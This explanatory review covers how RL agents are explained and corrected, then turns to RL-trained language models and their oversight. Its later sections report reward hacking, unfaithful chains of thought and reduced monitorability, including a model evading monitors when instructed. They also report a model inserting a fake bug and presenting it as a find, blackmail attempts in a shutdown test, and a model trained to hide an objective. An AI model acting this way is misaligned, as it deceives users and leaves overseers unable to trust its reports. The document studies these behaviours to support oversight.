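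Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, build on the world model that some agents already have. This network predicts the next state from the current state and an action, which lets an agent practise in simulation. The researchers added a reverse world model, which they trained on the same experience in backward order to predict the previous state. When a user names the action they wanted, the forward model predicts the state it would lead to, and the reverse model generates a picture of the state that should have come before.

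They tested these pictures on 70 people, using agents that made coffee in a game from odd ingredients such as lava. Each agent had trained in a kitchen that never changed. The researchers then changed the kitchen so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Participants had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and some also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot.

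| Change to the kitchen | Right with generated pictures | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

This is a large benefit, and people did not take significantly longer with the pictures. The explanations also help people who can't retrain an agent but can put a missing object back. However, the researchers deliberately made the agents depend on one exact layout, so the generated pictures resembled the kitchen before the tampering, and participants could spot the difference by comparing them with the snapshots. An agent trained in many kitchens would have no single expected layout, so its pictures might be harder to use.

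The first row of the table is closest to the problem of shortcuts. An agent that fails because an unnecessary object is missing must have been relying on that object. Even with the pictures, almost three-quarters of participants did not find this cause, perhaps because they did not expect an unnecessary object to matter.

### Whether people trusted the right agents

Better understanding does not always lead to calibrated trust. Madumal and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the StarCraft II agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. The explanations made no significant difference to any of these ratings. The researchers suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case people would have been right not to trust it more.

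In the coffee experiment, people who saw the generated pictures reported significantly more trust, even though every agent they saw had performed badly. If they were rating the agents, the pictures raised their trust when they should have lowered it. But the questionnaire included statements about "the tool", so people may have been rating the error reports, which were more helpful with the pictures. Zhang and colleagues' eight players gave the causal diagrams average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but there were no trust ratings of another explanation for comparison.

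People's opinions of the explanations are also a poor guide to what they have learned. The causal chains improved participants' predictions in StarCraft II but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood the agent. In the Pac-Man experiment, people who saw no counterfactual images were more satisfied than those who saw images from the older method (3.77 versus 3.20 out of 5). The new images did not raise satisfaction, and some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

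Asking people to choose between agents is a better test of calibration, because the researchers know which choice is right. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) did this in *xSRL* with 270 people and an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attacker sometimes forced the agent to take dangerous actions, and only some versions of the agent had a safety mechanism to counter this.

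The researchers compared three kinds of explanation. A local explanation gave two estimates for a single state, the expected reward and the expected cost of safety violations. A global explanation was a graph that grouped similar states and showed which actions led from one group to another. The third kind added the two estimates to the graph. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also chose the safer of two agents.

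| Explanation | Questions right, agent without safety mechanism | Questions right, agent with safety mechanism | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two estimates for one state | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Graph of the whole policy | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81% |

The graph helped people more than the local estimates did. Adding the estimates to the graph only raised the share of right answers from 73.7% to 77.4%, or 10 more out of 270. Most people chose the safer agent, but every participant had also watched videos of an unprotected agent failing under attack and a protected one succeeding. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations or the videos led people to choose well.

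Huber and colleagues did include such a group. They asked participants which of two Pac-Man agents they would choose to score more points and which to survive longer. People who had seen counterfactual images chose no better than people who had not, despite scoring higher on the test of understanding. The researchers think participants lacked knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. A person who recognises that one agent hunts ghosts and another avoids them can therefore still choose the wrong agent.

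## Reading and correcting the policy an agent has learned

The explanations in the user studies mostly describe an agent's behaviour or draw on its estimates of future reward. A developer who wants to correct an agent also needs to know what its policy contains. The developer can put the policy into a readable form, such as a decision tree or a short program, or keep the network and analyse its internal activity.

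### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then make a tree imitate it. Their method, VIPER, has five steps:

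1. The trained network plays several games, and the program records each state with the action the network chose.
2. The program gives each state a weight, which is larger if a wrong action there could cost more.
3. It draws a training set from the record, picking states with large weights more often, and fits a tree to it.
4. The tree plays the next games. The program adds the states the tree reaches to the record, along with the actions the network would have chosen there.
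5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times (80 rounds for the Atari game Pong) and keeps the best tree.

Step 4 provides the tree with examples from states that the network would never have entered but the tree may reach after a small mistake.

The weight of a state s is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network can expect from s and minₐ Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst action. For a network that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select telling moments. Suppose the record has 100 states, of which 90 have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 18. The ten critical states account for 180 of the total weight of 270, so they fill about two-thirds of the training set.

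Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why a copy can agree closely with the network and still perform badly. An expert moves left along a row of squares and steps down at one square to collect a reward of 30, while a reward of 29.5 lies at the right end (the numbers are illustrative). A copy that always goes left matches the expert on every square but one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing, whereas a copy that always goes right earns 29.5 despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

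On Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. An older imitation method that does not use the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. The trees used a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, rather than the screen image. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored about 4% less than the network.

Few people could follow trees of this size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. Such a tree therefore fails Lipton's first level of transparency. VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

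### Proving that a tree is safe

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. One of their tests was a simplified Pong with a single paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other sides. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes, and its average score over 50 games was the maximum possible. But the ball can start from infinitely many positions, and 50 games cover very few of them.

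The tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. A solver program can therefore search all starting states at once for a counterexample to a claim. Here the claim was that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen and moving down will be moving up again within 40 steps.

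The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem.

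This repair included all four steps of correction, from noticing the fault to checking the result, which the researchers did with a proof instead of a test score. But they repaired only the tree. The original network did not fail in this case, and they could not tell whether it failed in others. To benefit from the proof, a developer has to use the tree instead of the network.

The proof also required exact equations for how the game works. The researchers had no such equations for Atari's Pong, so they could only check how much the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds per state. A leading tool for checking networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

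An agent can score perfectly and still have a fault that shows up only when it is checked against a precise requirement. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Both the network and its tree scored perfectly, because the reward only required them to keep the pole from falling too far. But neither was stable, meaning that neither reliably brought the pole to rest upright. The researchers obtained a stable tree by instead copying a controller they had calculated from the equations of motion.

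### Policies written as programs

A short program can be easier to read than a tree with hundreds of nodes. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in a racing simulator. They specified in advance that a program could switch between several controllers of a kind engineers have long used, and left the search to find the numbers and when to switch.

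One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with the formula

acceleration = 3.97e + 0.01S − 48.79Δ

where e is the target engine speed minus the latest reading, S is the sum of the last five such differences, and Δ is the latest change in engine speed. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. Suppose the target is 0.44, the latest reading is 0.40 and the four before it were 0.39. The result is 0.159 + 0.002 − 0.488 = −0.33, so the program eases off even though the engine is below its target, because engine speed is rising quickly. An engineer can see from the formula what a lower target would do. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

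The search also relied on a trained network. It tried programs similar to the current one, adjusted their numerical parameters to imitate the network, and let the best one drive. It then added the situations that program encountered to those used for comparing programs with the network. Without a network to imitate, the search found only a slow program for the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one within twelve hours.

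The readable program took 61.6 seconds per lap on the easier track, 13% longer than the network's 54.3, and 158.9 seconds on the harder one, 45% longer than the network's 109.7. But when Verma and colleagues tested both on four tracks not used in training, the program finished all four, while the network crashed on every one.

These results suggested that a readable policy might adapt better to new conditions. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program survived the new tracks simply because it drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a more cautious reward:

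reward = βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. For a car driving parallel to the track, the reward simplifies to v(β − |d|). With the original β = 1, going faster increased the reward as long as |d| was below 1. With β = 0.5, going faster increases the reward only when |d| is below 0.5, and reduces it further out.

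The table compares average lap times in minutes and seconds. The figures for the program and the original network come from the 2018 experiments.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
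| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

The cautious reward thus corrected much of the fault without anyone looking inside a network. But it did not make training reliable. Just 13 of 30 networks on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg learned to complete their training track, and the percentages cover only those networks.

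Rajabpour and colleagues found a similar pattern in five grid puzzles, for which earlier researchers had trained policies on small grids and tested them on 100 × 100 grids. Rajabpour's team gave a simple network the same limited view of the grid as the programs, plus its own last action. The network achieved a perfect score at both sizes on four of the puzzles, while the programs did so on two. On one puzzle, the programs' average score fell from 0.81 to 0.21 on the large grid, while the network's stayed at 1. The team still expects programs to do better on tasks that need a structured memory, such as a stack. On the existing tests, however, the stronger reason to use programs is that people can read and check them, rather than how well they perform.

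A developer can also make only the safety rules readable and leave the choice of actions to the network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) do this in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* for shields, which are programs that block an agent's actions if the risk of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They replace the shield, usually a huge table, with a small tree that sorts situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe, and generate further small trees when a user asks about a particular situation. In their example, a user asks why a vehicle may not keep its speed and learns that only braking is safe less than five metres from an obstacle. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. They explain why an action is forbidden, but not why the network preferred it. The method also needs a model of the environment to calculate the risks.

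A readable copy of a policy is useful only where it matches the original. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) derives logical rules from an agent's behaviour and measures how well they match its choices for each action. A developer can then see, for example, that the rules for braking are accurate while those for turning are not.

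### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Concept bottlenecks force a classifier to base its output on concepts that people have chosen. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) adapts this design to agents that play Atari games. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. It then calculates relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle. A small network learns to choose actions based on these relations, and the VIPER algorithm turns the network into a decision tree.

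Across nine games, these agents did at least about as well as ordinary networks, and slightly better on five. They had the advantage of being given objects read almost perfectly from the game's memory, while the ordinary networks had to work from images. When the researchers simulated detection errors, the version that used a network instead of a tree still learned comparable policies on all but one game.

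In Pong, each player has to return the ball with a paddle. The researchers followed the tree's decisions and found that it often compared the height of its own paddle with the height of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

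The researchers tested this by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary networks, even though their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to show sensible play. Reading the agent's policy had revealed a shortcut that the opaque agents also used, much as reading the rules for pneumonia had revealed the asthma problem.

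To correct the readable agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects. The agent trained on the shorter list played well whether the opponent was visible or not. The repair was simple because the opponent had its own entry. The developer of an ordinary network, which has no such entry, would have to change the images, the reward or the training conditions.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that researchers had experimentally tested only 7% of the claims they based on saliency maps. Their own method adds up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of images, tracks the totals throughout training, and compares them with changes in the agent's behaviour. They use it in a custom version of Pong to study how different rewards change both what the agent responds to and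 how it plays.

### Finding plans inside a Sokoban agent

The other approach is to analyse a network that nobody designed to be readable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no separate model for predicting the effects of its actions, and the researchers wanted to know whether it planned anyway.

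They guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and likewise how the agent itself would next enter the square. To look for this information, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe took the 32 numbers g that one layer of the network held for that square and calculated a score for each possible answer k:

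score = wₖ · g

The vector wₖ contains the weights the probe has learned for that answer. Probes given the network's activity predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes given only the puzzle. The network therefore contained information about those moves, and the probes were not just computing them from the puzzle.

The predictions formed paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some puzzles the agent switched from a blocked route to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

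A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. To find out whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them by adding the probe's vector to the network's activity:

g′ = g + wₖ

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 32, with wₖ = (1, 2) and g = (0.5, −1). The score for answer k is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. After the change, g′ = (1.5, 1) and the score is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. If the agent uses this information, its behaviour should change to match.

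The researchers designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and tried to make the agent choose the long one, which it would normally avoid. They compared the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
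| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect. The comparison with random vectors was necessary because some of them also worked, which shows that disturbing the network can be enough to push the agent off the short route.

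In these puzzles, the researchers made the agent play worse on purpose. They also tried to steer it to solutions in puzzles it normally fails, and report that the results again fit their account of its plans. That comes closer to a correction, but someone has to know each puzzle's solution before inserting it. Steering also doesn't change the network's weights, so the agent would fail again next time.

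### Steering the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses the network of a maze agent with a known fault. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent with the cheese always near the upper right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

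The researchers first tried to predict the agent's choice from the layout of 5,000 mazes. Using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes separated, they were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. The agent had therefore learned something more complicated than either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner".

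The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity of those 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. If the channels influenced the agent mainly by registering where the cheese was, the replacement should affect the agent only when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes when the cheese was in the same place suggest that the channels also carry some other information the agent uses.

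The researchers could steer the agent by setting a single number in one of these channels to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 numbers at that stage of the network alone. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But this didn't always work, and it was harder to steer the agent to places far from its usual route to the corner.

To measure this control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the agent's steps along the direct path to a target. The result was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. If each step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1% of the time, so the edits influence where the agent goes but don't reliably control it. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also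 track it.

Analysing the network therefore showed how the agent represents one of its goals and let the researchers redirect it without retraining. But the fault remained, since the edited agent sometimes ignored its new target just as the original ignored the cheese. To get an agent that always goes to the cheese, a developer would probably do better to vary the cheese's position widely in training, as Langosco and colleagues did.

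### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

When an agent plays better than any person, its policy may contain knowledge that experts lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that distinguish the line of play it chose from worse lines it considered, and treated each direction as a possible concept.

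Many such directions could be meaningless, so the researchers tested whether each concept could help a learner. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. They also discarded concepts that were already common in human play.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, though with so few players, practice or easier positions could explain part of the improvement. The results suggest that the illustrative positions contain knowledge others can learn. The tests did not involve correcting the agent and, unlike the experiments on Sokoban and mazes, do not show that changing a concept inside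 it would change its moves predictably.

### Changing the reward

Developers often correct agents by watching them and adjusting the reward. Delfosse and colleagues did this in the game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than rescuing the joey, so agents stayed there to punch them. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, their agents completed the level every time. The researchers could have discovered the agents' original fault just by watching the game.

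An untrained Pong agent scores only about once in 2,230 steps, which gives it little to learn from, so researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. With this reward, winning shots came about once in 820 steps. The trained agents also stopped using the opponent's paddle as a shortcut. A developer could therefore have removed the shortcut without knowing it existed, but would then have had no reason to check for it.

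A new reward can also create a new fault. In a skiing game, the agent must pass between pairs of flags but is credited for this only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on its distance from the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They had to add a second reward, for speed, before it skied properly. This fault was obvious on the screen, but if the agent had instead learned a shortcut like the one in Pong from the new reward, its score would not have shown the problem.

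### The blind spot in Go programs

The most persistent fault of this kind is in programs that play the board game Go. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

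The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. A competent human player would notice the danger in time, but KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the stones. Strong players had trained with programs like KataGo for years without noticing this weakness. Once people knew of it, they could exploit it without a computer's help, and the same attack worked on other leading Go programs.

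People could understand how the attack works from the games alone, without looking inside KataGo. The obvious correction was to train KataGo on positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One repeatedly trained new attackers and then trained the Go program against them. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the original design was the cause.

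Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had apparently learned to deal with particular examples of it without learning the general rule. The transformer failed too, so the old network design is unlikely to have been the only cause.

Moving the coin in a few training levels worked as a repair in CoinRun, but it faced an easier test than the defences in Go. The CoinRun researchers placed the coin at random, whereas the Go attackers searched for remaining weaknesses. A repair that passes random tests may still fail against an opponent who looks for exceptions. None of the three Go defences was based on finding the calculation inside the network that misjudges the ring. Finding it might lead to a better repair, but the experiments on editing facts in language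 models suggest that locating a fault does not necessarily show how to remove it.

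## How far language models trained by reinforcement learning can be understood

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, which write code and carry out long tasks with software tools. Unlike a Go program or a maze agent, these models produce readable text about what they are doing. Whether that makes them more transparent depends on how the text relates to the process that produced their actions.

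### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Reinforcement learning then trains it further. The state is all the text so far, including the user's request, what the model has already written and any results from its tools. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible token a probability. The reward usually comes only after the answer is complete.

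One source of reward is human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. It gives each answer a score r, and a common formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores. Because the score predicts what people will like, a flattering answer can score higher than a correct one.

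The other main source of reward is a program that checks answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. In one widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1 each, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so training raises the likelihood of each right answer in proportion to 0.75, its distance above the average, and lowers that of each wrong answer in proportion to 0.25. Code that passes the tests by a trick gets the same reward as code that works, and developers call the use of such tricks reward hacking.

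Many of these models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that leads up to the answer or action. In the example, training reinforces every token of a right answer equally, including those in a mistaken step that happened not to make the answer wrong. Because the reward depends on the result, this training does not directly require the reasoning text to be a true account of how the model reached that result.

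### What a chain of thought leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a faithful chain of thought as one whose steps correspond to the mechanisms the model used. Researchers can't easily observe those mechanisms, so they usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and mentions the hint on 30 of them, its chain of thought is faithful 60% of the time by this measure. On the other 20 questions, the chain of thought gives some other reason for the answer, and a reader who didn't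 know about the hint would have no cause to doubt it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. In one, researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Another team gave hints about the user's opinion to three models trained to reason at length, and found them substantially more faithful than models without such training. However, the team used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

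Researchers who plant a hint know in advance what the model should mention, just as those who planted tags in X-rays knew which shortcut to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* instead uses ordinary questions without hints. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong. If the model regularly favours yes, neither argument shows why it gave those answers. Models that reason at length were again more faithful overall, but not completely.

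### Monitoring what models write

An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone catch a model misbehaving. In December 2025, OpenAI defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving the user. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to monitor even if the rest of its reasoning is unfaithful. However, *Lie to Me* cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

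OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be more monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. On tasks that needed little reasoning, though, the models' reasoning text became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI also found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

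A related measure, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), researchers gave models more than 14,000 tasks with such instructions, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while reasoning. Most models complied less than 10% of the time, and further training on checkable answers reduced compliance by more than a factor of ten. Low controllability helps monitoring because it suggests that a model can't readily tailor its reasoning to a reader. In this respect, more reinforcement learning made the reasoning text more useful as evidence.

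That could change if the reward depended on the reasoning text. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing a test by cheating and 0 for failing honestly, and an automated grader deducts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly then earns 0, the same as failing, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. The penalty meant to discourage cheating would instead teach the model not to mention it. For this reason, OpenAI's policy is to hide the chain of thought from graders during reinforcement learning.

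The policy has not always worked. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had scored reasoning text in some training runs for recent models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

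### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's more detailed documentation, which describes monitorability as significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

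According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of the models from GPT-5 to Astra found that newer models can more often solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. OpenAI's researchers attribute this partly to greater ability, but also to the models' design, the training methods and efforts to save computation. If saving computation is part of the cause, developers might recover some transparency by letting models reason at greater length. The researchers also caution that a model's ability to change its reasoning text does not prove that it intends to deceive.

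OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall, meaning it more reliably does what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring only if monitors detect misbehaviour equally well in both models. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80% of cases, giving 80 flags. A successor would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 40%. Monitors can also detect many kinds of misbehaviour from a model's actions, so the fall in flags may well reflect better behaviour. But the less a model writes about its reasons, the harder it is to tell whether it misbehaves less or is caught less often.

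In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reports that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing models to get worse. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants developers to agree not to scale past certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

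### Reading words the model has not written

Reading a model's internal activity could replace reading its text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At every token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, h, which each layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a matrix W_U converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. The lists in the middle layers are hard to read because later layers will still transform them. The Jacobian lens estimates the overall effect of those later layers. For each layer ℓ, it calculates how a small change in h there would alter the final list at the same token and at every later one, and averages the result over 1,000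 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the numbers in a middle layer, h, by J_ℓ and then by W_U gives a score for each word. For example, suppose h is (2, 1) and J_ℓ turns it into (2, 4). If the first number is the score for "rugby" and the second is the score for "soccer", then "soccer" would get a probability of 88%, assuming these are the only two words and the scores aren't scaled further.

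Averaging over many texts shows what the activity tends to make the model say, now or later, whereas a single text would mostly show what the model is about to write there. The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever writes them.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. After they swapped the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the sentence.

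The model's internal representation of each concept can be split into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping it for the lens part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The lens therefore captures a small part of what the model represents, but that part determines which concepts can appear in the model's answers.

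This let the researchers look for reasons that a model had not written down. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before the model wrote any word related to deception.

In the most revealing test, an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 didn't blackmail the executive in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. It then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Its good behaviour therefore depended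 partly on recognising the test, which nobody could have established from its actions alone.

The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (an instruction hidden in material the model reads) appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless, as are some later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also found that routine processing bypasses the part of the activity that the lens reads. They warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass it too, so a reading with no sign of misbehaviour does not show that a model is harmless.

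### Searching for a hidden objective

A blind audit tests the argument's first claim more directly than any of these cases. One team trains a model to have a particular fault, and another tries to discover the fault without being told what it is. For such an audit in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to exploit these biases while hiding this objective from users. They then compared auditors who could examine the model's internals with auditors who could only use the model.

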